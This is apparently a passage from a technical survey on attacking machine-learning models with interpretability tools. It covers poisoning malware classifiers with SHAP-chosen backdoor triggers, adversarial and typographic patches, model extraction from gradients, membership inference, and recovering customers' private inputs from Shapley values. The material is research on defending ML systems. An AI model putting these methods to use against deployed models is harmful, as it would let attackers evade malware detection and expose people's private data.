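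These two sums suggest different strategies. An attacker can combine influential columns with values that are rare, or that favour neither class strongly, so that few genuine files contradict the association the model is meant to learn. Alternatively, the attacker can copy a combination that already occurs in many harmless files. That trigger is harder to notice, but it has to compete with the patterns the model has already learned from genuine data.

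Severi and colleagues tested the strategies on EMBER, a public collection of 1.1 million Windows files, each described by 2,351 features. They trained two classifiers, one using decision trees and one a neural network, on 600,000 labelled files. They also attacked classifiers of PDF files and Android applications. Their main measure was the share of malware that the poisoned classifier still caught once the trigger was present, counting only files that a clean classifier had caught.

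| Files and classifier | Limits on the attacker | Poisoned share of training data | Malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | May change any column, uses 8 | 1% | under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | May change any column, uses 32 | 1% | 5% |
| Windows, decision trees | Only 17 columns, black-box access | 1% | 45% |
| PDF, random forest | Only columns an editing tool can change, uses 30 | 1.5% | 21% |
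| Android, linear model | Additions only, scores from a surrogate, uses 30 | 2% | 43% |

On the Windows decision trees with no limits on columns, accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a company that tested only such files would have little reason to suspect an attack. The neural network was harder to attack, and success depended more on the size of the trigger. With a 128-column trigger, the network caught less than 1% of the malware.

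An important column is useful to an attacker only if they can change it without breaking the program. Many columns in EMBER summarise the file in ways that are very hard to control, and others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues found only 17 that they could set separately in arbitrary Windows files. Some files were unsuitable even for these changes, and only 61% to 66% of the malware they altered still behaved maliciously.

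Not having the model hindered the attacker less. Severi and colleagues computed SHAP values on the neural network and used them to attack the decision trees. When the attacker could use any column, the poisoned classifier caught about 18% of the malware. Giving the attacker only a fifth of the training data changed the result by about four percentage points. Which columns have high leverage therefore seems to depend quite a lot on the data, not just on the particular model. An attack with all these handicaps at once was much weaker. It reduced the share of malware caught by about 11% when 1% of the training data was poisoned and by about 40% when 4% was.

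In another set of runs, with 17 columns and 1% of the data poisoned, the decision trees still caught 56% to 59% of the malware under the first strategy and 83% under the second. The triggers that blend in best were much less effective. The 56% is higher than the 45% in the table, even though the table's attacker had only black-box access, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

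It's harder to know how much SHAP contributes to the success. The main comparisons are between strategies that all use it, and a trigger made of random columns might also work if it appeared in enough training files. The random map in Shirian and Vadaei's experiment shows why a random control matters. The SHAP values also come from a model trained on clean data, while the attack depends on what a new model will learn from poisoned data. The transfer results suggest that the same columns often matter in both models, but the new model could learn to rely on a column that the clean one barely used.

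## Attacks built from the patterns a network responds to

Importance scores help an attacker choose which parts of an input to change. An attacker can also use activation maximisation to find a pattern that strongly activates the network, then add that pattern to the input. Activation maximisation is almost the same computation as the search for an adversarial example.

### One objective, four kinds of image

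We can write both searches as

maximise a(x) over all x in C

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, often a class output, and C is the set of images that the search may return. The result also depends on whether the search starts from noise or from a photograph.

| Starting point | What the search may change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Everything, with a prior that favours natural images | Feature visualisation |
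| Noise | Everything, with no prior | Fooling image |
| One photograph | Every pixel, by a small amount | Adversarial example |
| Many photographs | One small region, by any amount | Adversarial patch |

An attacker can use a researcher's failed visualisation, such as the coloured static that a network classifies as a bell pepper, as a fooling image. Papernot and colleagues mention another from the 2015 work of Nguyen's group, a noisy image that a network confidently classified as a television. Because a fooling image has no source class, the attacker doesn't have to disguise changes to a real object and can alter the image as much as they like. An adversarial example has to keep looking like the original photograph, so the attacker can make only small changes.

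An adversarial patch is a small picture that an attacker adds to a scene. To make one, the attacker optimises the patch p over many photographs x and positions l:

maximise the average of log P(target class | x with p at l)

People can usually see the patch, but they may not realise it changes the network's answer. The same patch can work in scenes the attacker has never seen, because the search averages over photographs and positions. An attacker could print it and place it beside an object.

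An attack also has to make the target class score higher than every other class, while a visualisation only needs a strong response. Attackers therefore usually maximise the target's probability, or the gap between its score and those of the other classes, rather than its raw score.

When the saliency-map attack started from a completely black image, its results fell between fooling images and visualisations. The attack used no naturalness prior, yet four of the ten results were recognisable digits. Its restrictions probably helped. It could only turn pixels white on a black background, like the white-on-black digits in the training data, and it stopped as soon as the network gave the target class. Papernot and colleagues don't describe the other six results as clearly recognisable, so such restrictions can't be relied on to replace a prior.

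### Why adversarially trained networks give recognisable pictures

Adversarial training attacks the training images and adjusts the weights until the network classifies the attacked images correctly. The input gradients of these networks tend to follow patterns that people recognise, according to several studies cited in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). Gradient ascent can therefore produce a recognisable picture with little or no prior.

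To see why, suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs using two patterns. The first, c, is the shape of the head, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, except in a tenth of photographs, where it has the wrong sign. The second, f, is a faint texture that people don't notice. It is always 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs.

Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it might produce the score

z(cat) − z(dog) = c + 20f

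This classifies every photograph correctly. Even for a cat with a misleading head shape, the score is −1 + 2 = 1. The three searches then give very different results:

- With no prior and a norm of at most 1, the best image has c = 0.05 and f = 0.999. It is almost pure texture, and the score is about 20.
- With a prior that rules out fine texture, the best image has c = 1 and f = 0. It shows a cat's head, but the score is only 1.
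- Starting from a typical dog, with a score of −3, a change of size 0.3 raises the score to about 3. The network now answers "cat", although the change is almost entirely texture.

The prior makes the picture recognisable by hiding the pattern that affects this network most.

Suppose we train the network against attacks of size 0.3. An attacker can move a cat's texture from 0.1 to −0.2, so the original score would be wrong on every attacked photograph. A score that uses only c is right 90% of the time with or without an attack, because the attacker can lower c only from 1 to 0.7. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network towards using c, and activation maximisation produces a cat's head without any prior.

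To make this network call a dog a cat, an attacker has to change c by more than 1, which makes the dog look more like a cat. Heshmati and colleagues similarly say that most attacks on robust networks either fail or produce visible, meaningful changes. They suggest using the altered images as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the network to give another answer.

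In the example, making the network robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 100% to 90%. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list lower accuracy on ordinary images and heavy computation as known drawbacks of adversarial training.

A recognisable picture is better evidence about a network's features if the search produced it without a prior. But adversarial training only discourages reliance on patterns that the training attacks can change. A small change to each pixel won't turn sand into grass, so a network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them can keep relying on the grass. An attacker could still exploit this by pasting in a patch of lawn.

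### Attacks on features that share units

In the cat example, the attacker used a texture that really did distinguish cats from dogs. Attacks may also exploit superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature changes the apparent strength of others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the network's reading of feature j is

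aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum is over all the other features. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so this sum is usually small. An attacker can choose a combination that makes it large.

Imagine a network that stores the evidence for four classes in only two numbers. Evidence for class 3 cancels evidence for class 1, and evidence for class 4 cancels evidence for class 2. The scores for the first two classes are

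z₁ = x₁ − x₃

z₂ = x₂ − x₄

With evidence of (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), class 1 wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If an attacker lowers x₁ by 0.04 and raises x₂ and x₃ by 0.04, class 1 still has the most evidence, 0.56 against 0.54 for class 2. But the small amount of evidence for class 3, though too little for class 3 to win, reduces class 1's score to 0.52. Class 2's score is 0.54, so the network gives the wrong answer.

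Stevinson and colleagues tested this mechanism on small networks trained for a similar task, where they could recompute the correct answer after each attack. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the direction their formula predicted (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97).

The failed attacks are stronger evidence than this match, because for these linear networks the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and a gradient attack would follow it with or without superposition. In their review of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026) similarly caution that an attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause.

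Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between models. Between separately trained networks, 98% of attacks transferred when correlations in the training data led the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, compared with 5% when the arrangement varied freely.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and attacked the network. In one attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", the altered pixels also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted these side effects. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

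Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern without the narrow layer. Strengthening weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The mechanism therefore seems important in heavily compressed networks and much less important in others. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

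Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks, features overlapped about half as much in the adversarially trained network as in the other. This would help explain why robust networks are easier to interpret, since a unit that represents fewer things should produce a clearer picture.

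They had no direct way to measure superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The activations of robust versions were easier to reconstruct, and an iterated attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit their hypothesis. But a network that has learned to ignore fragile textures also has fewer patterns to represent, so the results don't show whether superposition or reliance on those textures is the main cause of ResNet18's vulnerability.

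### Pasting one photograph into another

All the attacks above rely on optimisation. A person can also look at visualisations of a network's features, guess what would confuse the network, and try it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) found several attacks this way.

An activation atlas maps the patterns that a layer represents. To make one for Inception-V1, Carter and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these lists of activations on a plane so that similar ones were close together, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. They then synthesised an image for each average.

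They also estimated how much each cell supports each class by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the class score and summing the results. This is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer. A person can compare the estimates for two classes to look for patterns that favour one over the other.

Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" and noticed a pattern that favoured the shark but also strongly supported "baseball". They guessed that the network used the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball".

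A comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver" similarly suggested that the network was using a detector for steam locomotives to recognise air tanks. A third comparison linked noodles more strongly to "wok" than to "frying pan". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect, as the atlas had suggested. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contained more noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, this attack exposes a pattern in the data, unlike the baseball attack, which exposes a confusion between two things that look alike.

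To see how often such attacks work, the researchers tried ten pasted pictures for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs. The network switched to the target class about two times in five. Choosing the best size and the best of four corners for each photograph raised this to about one in two, though some of the gain comes from having more attempts. They acknowledge that optimised adversarial patches are far more reliable, that many class comparisons don't suggest an attack, and that they tested only one network.

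### Written words

An attacker can fool CLIP, the model that matches images with text, with a handwritten word. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple that CLIP recognised as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". CLIP also classified a picture of a dog as a pizza because the picture contained the word "pizza".

The contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) trace these typographic attacks to an observation by Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, that the model was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, he suggested trying to mislead it with words. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked both when CLIP chose the class name that best matched an image and when a simple classifier used CLIP's activations.

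Studying individual neurons suggested more specific attacks. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating this neuron with the string made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

This is a better test of the neuron's role than the iPod example. CLIP could match the written word "iPod" to the class name "iPod" without any neuron for the general idea of a music player. The string "$$$" doesn't contain the words "piggy bank", so the model needs some association between them. The finance neuron is a plausible link, but other neurons might respond to dollar signs too.

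According to The Decoder, OpenAI considered the weakness peculiar to CLIP and attributed it to training on images and text together. The team had studied only one version of the model, so this explanation was partly a guess.

### Patches made with a generator

Pasted-image attacks depend on a person noticing a suspicious pattern. An attacker can automate part of this search by optimising values inside an image generator instead of the pixels of a patch. The resulting patches contain coherent shapes and textures, as do the images from activation maximisation with a generator.

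*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (2022) calls these feature-level attacks and compares them to the false eyes on a ringlet butterfly's wings, which startle predators. The false eyes work on different observers, against different backgrounds and in different viewing conditions. People can also describe them easily, unlike most pixel-level patches.

In one example, researchers made patches to make ResNet50 classify bees as flies. The network assigned "fly" an average probability of 66% with a pixel-level patch and 94% with a feature-level patch. The researchers then inserted an ordinary image into a photograph that the network had correctly classified as a bee with 56% confidence, and the network classified the altered photograph as a fly with 98% confidence.

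A generator can add details that have nothing to do with the network's answer, so an object in the patch may not be the reason the patch works. Pasting a photograph of that object into a new scene tests whether the object itself has the effect, without the generator. A single success doesn't show how often the attack works.

### Whether a successful attack confirms the interpretation

When someone predicts an attack from a picture of a feature and the attack works, that is some evidence, though not proof, that they have understood the feature. Before anyone had looked at the atlas, there was little reason to expect that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network label it a shark. An optimised patch gives no such evidence, because the search can succeed without anyone having a theory about the network.

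But the baseball attack might have worked because the baseball covered the part of the photograph that identified the whale, not because its stitching resembles teeth. Carter and colleagues checked for this by also pasting in patches of random noise. If noise changes the answer to "great white shark" as often as the baseball does, the baseball's appearance isn't responsible.

A noise patch is a limited control, though, because random noise differs from a baseball in almost every respect. It can also push a network towards unrelated classes, as Jain and colleagues found with unnatural stand-ins for missing patches. A better control would differ from the baseball only in the property that supposedly matters.

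Suppose a baseball changes the network's answer to "great white shark" in 400 of 1,000 whale photographs, random noise does so in 20, and a white ball without stitching does so in 380. Noise rarely works, so covering part of the whale doesn't explain the attack's success. The plain ball works almost as often as the baseball, so the stitching adds very little and the explanation based on it is probably wrong, even though the attack succeeded 40% of the time. If the plain ball had worked in only 50 photographs, that explanation would be much more plausible.

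Even then, the effect might not pass through the detector in the atlas. To test this, a researcher with access to the weights can paste in the baseball but hold the detector's activation at its value for the original photograph. If the attack succeeds on 100 photographs instead of 400, most of its effect depends on that detector. If it still succeeds on 390, the baseball mainly changes the answer in some other way.

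It is harder to establish why a detector responds to two things. Carter and colleagues think that stitching and teeth excite the same detector because they look alike. The network might instead represent two unrelated features with overlapping directions, and the baseball attack would still work. Changing the stitching from red to blue would help distinguish these explanations, since it should weaken the attack if the resemblance to a pink mouth matters.

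The same controls apply to written words. A note saying "iPod" covers part of the apple, so it is natural to compare it with a note of the same size that has an unrelated word in the same handwriting. If both notes make the model stop answering "apple" but only the first makes it answer "iPod", the model stopped answering "apple" because the note covered part of the fruit, and it answered "iPod" because of the written word.

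A failed attack doesn't disprove an interpretation either. Adding noodles may raise the score for "wok", but not enough to outweigh a clear view of a frying pan. Measuring changes in the class scores as well as the label would reveal this smaller effect.

Finally, adding a baseball to a whale photograph can show that a baseball activates the shark detector, but ordinary photographs of sharks rarely contain baseballs. To test whether the network normally recognises sharks by their teeth, researchers would need to cover or alter the teeth in real shark photographs and measure how much the shark score falls.

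## What explanations reveal about a model and its data

Some attackers want information, such as a copy of the model, the identities of people in its training data, or private details about someone whose prediction a service has explained. Importance scores help them because a list of scores contains far more information than a predicted label.

### What one gradient gives away

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants on income, debt and years in work, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

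z = 3 × income − 2 × debt + 0.5 × years − 1

The bank approves anyone with a positive score. An attacker who sees only "approved" or "rejected" learns whether z is positive for each applicant they submit, and needs many applicants to work out the weights. If the bank returns z itself, each answer gives an equation with four unknowns, so four well-chosen applicants are enough. If the bank also returns the gradient of z, one applicant is enough. The gradient, (3, −2, 0.5), is the list of weights, and the attacker can then calculate the constant from z.

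The gradient still reveals the weights if the model returns a probability p instead of z. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the weights, so for an applicant with p = 0.8 it is (0.48, −0.32, 0.08), and dividing by 0.16 gives the weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) uses the same calculation to recover a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel images from a single query. Without the gradient, this would take 784 queries.

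Gradient times input is no safer when the attacker chose the input. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, point out that releasing it amounts to releasing the gradient, because the attacker can divide each score by the input value. (This fails only for values of zero.)

A deep network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so a single gradient describes the model only near the input where it was computed. An attacker therefore has to combine many explanations or settle for learning less than the whole model.

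### Five ways to obtain an explanation

The 25 attacks that Oksuz and colleagues review include 13 on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on inversion, with one attack counted under two headings. They identify five routes by which an attacker can get hold of an explanation:

1. *The service returns it.* The attacker submits an input and receives importance scores along with the prediction.
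2. *The attacker computes it.* For example, they train a surrogate on the target's predictions and explain the surrogate.
3. *It leaks from another person's report.* A customer shares the explanation of their own prediction, or the attacker intercepts or steals it.
4. *The attacker has inside access.* Some explanations require the weights or details of training. Cohen and Giryes, for example, infer membership from self-influence, a measure of how much a training record affects the model's result on that same record.
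5. *The owner publishes it.* An owner may release a simplified model as a global explanation. Naretto and colleagues found that such a model can leak more about who was in the training data than the original does, and the owner can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

How attackers get the scores affects what they can learn. People who query a service usually know the input, so they can only use the scores to learn about the model or its training data. Someone who steals a customer's report doesn't know the input and may be able to work it out from the scores.

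An explanation that attackers compute themselves adds no information to the predictions and data they started with, but it can help them use those predictions better. Oksuz and colleagues report that an image attack by Yan and colleagues kept part of the benefit of explanations when the attackers had to derive the explanations themselves.

### Recovering a network from its gradients

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when the input crosses a boundary where a hidden unit switches on or off. Milli and colleagues use these changes to recover the units one by one. Take a network with two hidden units:

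f(x) = 5 max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁)

An attacker who doesn't know this formula asks for gradients at points along a line:

| Input | Active units | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | Neither | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | First | (3, 4) |
| (2, 1) | Both | (1, 4) |

Between the first two points the gradient changes by (3, 4), which is the first unit's weights, (0.6, 0.8), multiplied by its output weight, 5. Between the last two it changes by (−2, 0), which is the second unit's weights, (1, 0), multiplied by −2. The attacker doesn't know where the changes occur, so the algorithm finds them by binary search. It checks the gradient halfway between two points, keeps a half in which the gradient changes, and repeats until the points are so close that probably only one unit switches between them.

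The change in gradient doesn't show which side of the boundary a unit is active on. Both −2 max(0, x₁) and −2 max(0, −x₁) change the gradient by (−2, 0) as x₁ rises through zero. The attacker finds each unit's active side by querying the model at two more points per hidden unit and solving a set of linear equations.

Milli and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers a network with h hidden units, with high probability, from O(h log h) queries. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of input elements. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. If each query returned one number, it would supply at most one equation, so the attacker would need roughly 78,500 queries. A gradient supplies 784 numbers at once, so the attacker needs at least about 100 queries, and the algorithm comes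 fairly close to this minimum.

The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output. It also requires three conditions on the hidden units' weight lists:

- Each has length 1.
- No two point in the same or opposite directions.
- They are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Rescaling or merging units can satisfy the first two conditions without changing the function, but linear independence rules out any network with more hidden units than input elements. The attacker also needs exact gradients at inputs of their own choosing.

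### How many queries gradients save in practice

For other networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a surrogate to match both the target's predictions and its gradients by adding the squared difference between the two models' gradients to the usual loss. On handwritten digits, a convolutional surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when queries returned only predictions.

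| Target network | Images | Approximate reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Digits | 1,000 times |
| Two layers | Digits | 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | At least 100 times |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 times |

The saving shrinks for the larger networks, which are closer to the models a company would want to protect. The figures for VGG11 and ResNet-18 also refer to a surrogate with only 75% accuracy.

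The advantage of gradients over class probabilities looks larger when measured in queries than in numbers received. Ten gradients of a 784-pixel image contain at least 7,840 numbers, and 1,000 sets of ten class probabilities contain 10,000. Gradients may help mainly because each one contains so many numbers. This makes little difference to an attacker who pays per query, but it suggests that the length and precision of an answer matter as much as whether it is called an explanation.

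In these experiments, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and the attacker queried images from the same dataset. Milli and colleagues also relaxed each condition. Gradients still reduced the number of queries needed tenfold when a VGG11 surrogate imitated a ResNet-18, but they helped very little when a ResNet-18 surrogate imitated a VGG11. When the attacker sent random noise instead of images of digits, 10 gradient queries gave the surrogate 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries gave it 71%. Gradients seem especially useful to an attacker without suitable images.

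Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, designed an attack for this situation. The attacker trains a generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, because these images teach the surrogate most. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel. If f is the target's output, g is the surrogate's, and we measure their disagreement as (f − g)², the gradient is

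2(f − g)(∇f − ∇g)

The attacker can compute everything here except ∇f, the target's input gradient. An earlier attack, DFME, estimates this gradient by changing the image slightly and querying the target again, while MEGEX takes it directly from the explanation.

On CIFAR-10, where the target was 95.5% accurate, the surrogates reached the following accuracies:

| Queries | With gradients (MEGEX) | Without (DFME) |
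|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

MEGEX needs six queries where DFME needs seven, only a small saving, so most of this gain must come from having an exact gradient instead of a rough estimate. The true gap may be smaller, though. "Data-Free Model Extraction", the paper that introduced DFME, reported 88.1% accuracy at 20 million queries, which Miura and colleagues couldn't reproduce. Miura's team also restarted any run whose surrogate was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, so a real attacker might need more attempts than the averages suggest.

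On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, gradients made no difference, and both attacks reached 92.5% with 2 million queries. Miura and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough to learn without gradients. The choice of loss also mattered, because one common loss produced gradients that were too small to train the generator well, even though their direction was exact.

Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a later version of this work, MEGEX matched DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an eighth of the queries. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also helped the attacker on two easier datasets, but helped less on CIFAR-10. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad. They trained the surrogate only to match the scores, so a smoothed gradient was still a good target. MEGEX uses the gradient to decide how to change each generated image,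 so distortions in the gradient probably do more harm.

### Using importance scores to choose queries

An attacker can also use importance scores to choose the next queries. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) attacked models of tabular data this way, using only the predicted label and a LIME or SHAP explanation. They started with a few realistic records for each class, changed each record's most important columns, and sent the altered records as new queries. They then trained a surrogate on all the answers.

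LIME is more useful to an attacker here than SHAP because, for tables, it also gives a threshold for each column. In one example, a model recommended growing oranges on a field with a humidity of 91.71. LIME gave a threshold of about 88.5, so the attacker set the humidity to 88.49, just below it, in the next query. SHAP shows only that humidity matters, so the attacker has to guess which way and how far to change it.

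On a dataset of iris flowers, 10 queries produced a surrogate that always agreed with the target decision tree on test data, while two earlier attacks needed 246 and 361. On a census dataset used to predict income, a surrogate built with 1,000 queries agreed with the target decision tree 93.7% of the time. Earlier attacks needed 18,323 and 244,188 queries, but they recovered the tree completely. Oksuz and colleagues took the figures for the earlier attacks from previous papers rather than rerunning them, so the comparison is rough.

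Some of the attack's success also came from the realistic records the attacker started with. On one medical dataset, a surrogate trained on only five of these records per class was already fairly accurate before the attacker had sent any queries. The attack worked best on simple models. For a logistic regression on the income data, agreement reached only 77% when the attacker altered just the most important column, compared with 95% when the attacker altered the top five.

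The attack failed on images because the LIME and SHAP scores for single pixels were all about equally strong, so the attacker couldn't use them to choose which pixel to change. Milli and colleagues also used scores for single pixels, in the form of gradients, but they trained their surrogate on all the scores at once, so no single pixel had to stand out. Pixel-level explanations can therefore be very useful for training a surrogate even when they are nearly useless for choosing queries.

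A counterfactual explanation gives more direct help in choosing queries, because it is an input just across the boundary where the model's answer changes. Oksuz and colleagues cite recent work that recovers whole decision trees exactly from such explanations.

### Inferring who was in the training data

A membership inference attack starts with a record that the attacker already has, such as a patient's file. Models usually have a lower loss on records they have seen in training, so a simple attack guesses "member" when the loss is below a threshold. Calculating the loss requires the correct label, which the attacker may not have. Shokri and colleagues instead use the spread of the importance scores φᵢ around their mean μ:

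Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

Attackers guess that a record was a member of the training data when its gradient scores vary little from one input element to another. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so records near the boundary are more likely to be new. Near the boundary, small changes to the input can have large effects on the prediction, and the gradient scores vary more from element to element.

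In the loan example, suppose the model approves a training applicant with probability 0.9 and a new applicant with probability 0.6. The gradients of these probabilities are 0.09 and 0.24 times the weights (3, −2, 0.5). Their variances are about 0.1 and 0.72, so the attacker can easily tell the two applicants apart.

For this model, though, the variance depends only on p, so an attacker who can already see the probability gains nothing from the gradient. The explanation matters if the bank releases only a decision and its reasons, which Shokri and colleagues describe as a realistic case. In a deep network, the gradient isn't a fixed list of weights times p(1 − p), so it can contain information that the probability doesn't. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack Shokri and colleagues trained on the whole list of scores did slightly better than one using only the variance.

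The attack only works if the model treats training records differently from new ones. A model that is equally confident about both gives the attacker nothing to measure. Shokri and colleagues tested this with synthetic data:

- With few input elements, variance was unrelated to membership. The data filled the space densely, so training records and new ones were equally likely to lie near the boundary. Attacks based on the loss failed too.
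- With more elements, variance and membership became correlated.
- With a very large number, the correlation weakened again, because the model was no longer learning the training data well.

Leakage also depended on the explanation method. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation leaked membership, but less than the plain gradient. SmoothGrad was more resistant, which Shokri and colleagues attribute to its use of noisy inputs unlike the training data. They warn that such inputs can also make an explanation less accurate. SmoothGrad may resist because averaging over nearby inputs blurs whatever is special about one training record. The average still describes the model's general behaviour, which would explain why SmoothGrad did nothing to stop Milli and colleagues from copying the model.

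A fixed threshold can misclassify records that are easy for any model. A typical applicant with a high income, for example, may get a low variance whether or not the bank trained on their file. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) therefore uses likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the observed variance would be if the record had been in the training data and if it hadn't. A variance of 0.1 is fairly good evidence of membership if it is five times as probable for a member as for a non-member, but no evidence if it is equally probable for both.

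### How much of an attack's success comes from the explanation

Oksuz and colleagues describe a different kind of membership attack, published by Liu and colleagues in 2024. The attacker ranks the parts of an image by importance score, alters the most or least important ones, and records how the model's confidence falls as more of the image changes. Confidence tends to fall differently for training images and new ones, so the attacker trains a second classifier to tell the two apart.

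Across seven explanation methods on CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931. The AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random training image a higher membership score than a random new image, so guessing would score 0.5. A stricter measure is the share of training images the attack can identify while mislabelling only 0.1% of new images as training images. That share was 2.2% to 3.7%, so out of 10,000 images of each kind, the attack would correctly identify 220 to 370 training images and mislabel 10 new ones. This is a small share of the dataset, but it could be serious for the people the attacker identifies.

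Much of this success came from the way the attack queries the model. Liu and colleagues also tried a version without explanations, which divided the image into segments and altered those, and it too did substantially better than older attacks. The AUCs also fell within a narrow range, even though Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP score images very differently. If the attack depended mainly on the exact scores, we might expect the results to vary more. The explanations did help, but we cannot tell how much from the attack's improvement over earlier ones.

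In DeepLeak (2026), Ben Hmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods and reported up to 74.9% more membership leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks. That is the largest relative gain, so it could come from a case where the earlier attack detected little leakage. Their more useful result, as Oksuz and colleagues present it, is that properties of the scores, such as their sensitivity and sparsity (how few elements received a sizeable score), predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

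An average can also hide large differences between individuals. Outliers and records that are hard for a model to learn tend to leak more than others. Ma and colleagues therefore attacked only records they expected to be vulnerable, which made their guesses more reliable but left most people's membership unknown.

### Recovering training records and recovering explained inputs

An inversion attack may recover a record from the training data or the input that someone asked the model to explain. These are separate risks, because a service can leak a customer's details through an explanation even if its model was never trained on them.

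The most direct leak of training data comes from methods that explain a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues found that these methods often use a training record to explain the model's prediction for that same record. An attacker who sends random queries soon starts getting the same records back, because a few unusual ones influence predictions for almost any input. The researchers therefore designed an algorithm that looks for inputs on which the records it has already recovered would have little influence. On data with many columns, it recovered almost the entire training set. Members of minority groups were at particular risk because their records were more unusual.

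Importance scores don't contain training records, but they can reveal the explained input. In the loan example, suppose the bank gives customers Shapley values and removes a column by substituting its average over all applicants, 0.5. For a linear model, the Shapley value for income is then

φ = 3 × (income − 0.5)

An attacker submits two applications of their own, with incomes of 0.2 and 0.6, and gets Shapley values for income of −0.9 and 0.3. The value rises by 1.2 when income rises by 0.4, so the weight on income is 3. The value is therefore zero at an income of 0.5. If the attacker then sees a Shapley value of 1.2 for income in another customer's report, that customer's income must be 0.5 + 1.2/3 = 0.9.

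According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values allow this kind of perfect reconstruction for linear regression. Commercial services usually return approximations, and most models aren't linear, so the attacker has to learn an approximate relationship.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao showed in 2022 that this attack can work on commercial platforms. They tested explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM with four types of model. Oksuz and colleagues report that neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and that the attack recovered important columns more reliably than unimportant ones.

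The loan example suggests why an attacker can recover important columns more accurately. If the bank's approximation adds an error of 0.05 to each Shapley value, the attacker's estimate of income, which has a weight of 3, is wrong by 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The weight for years in work is only 0.5, so the same error makes that estimate wrong by 0.1. A column with a weight of zero always gets a Shapley value of zero, which reveals nothing about the customer's entry in that column. The columns that are easiest to recover are therefore also the ones a customer would most want the bank to explain.

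### Reconstructing images and hidden attributes

A saliency map has the same layout as the photograph it explains, so it can show where objects were and what shape they had. Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a network to reconstruct photographs from the target model's predictions and saliency maps. They trained it on a separate set of images for which they could obtain both, then applied it to explanations of other people's photographs. Oksuz and colleagues report that reconstructions were more accurate with the maps than with predictions alone. The results were better when the network processed the map as an image instead of flattening it into a list, which suggests that the layout was an important part of what leaked.

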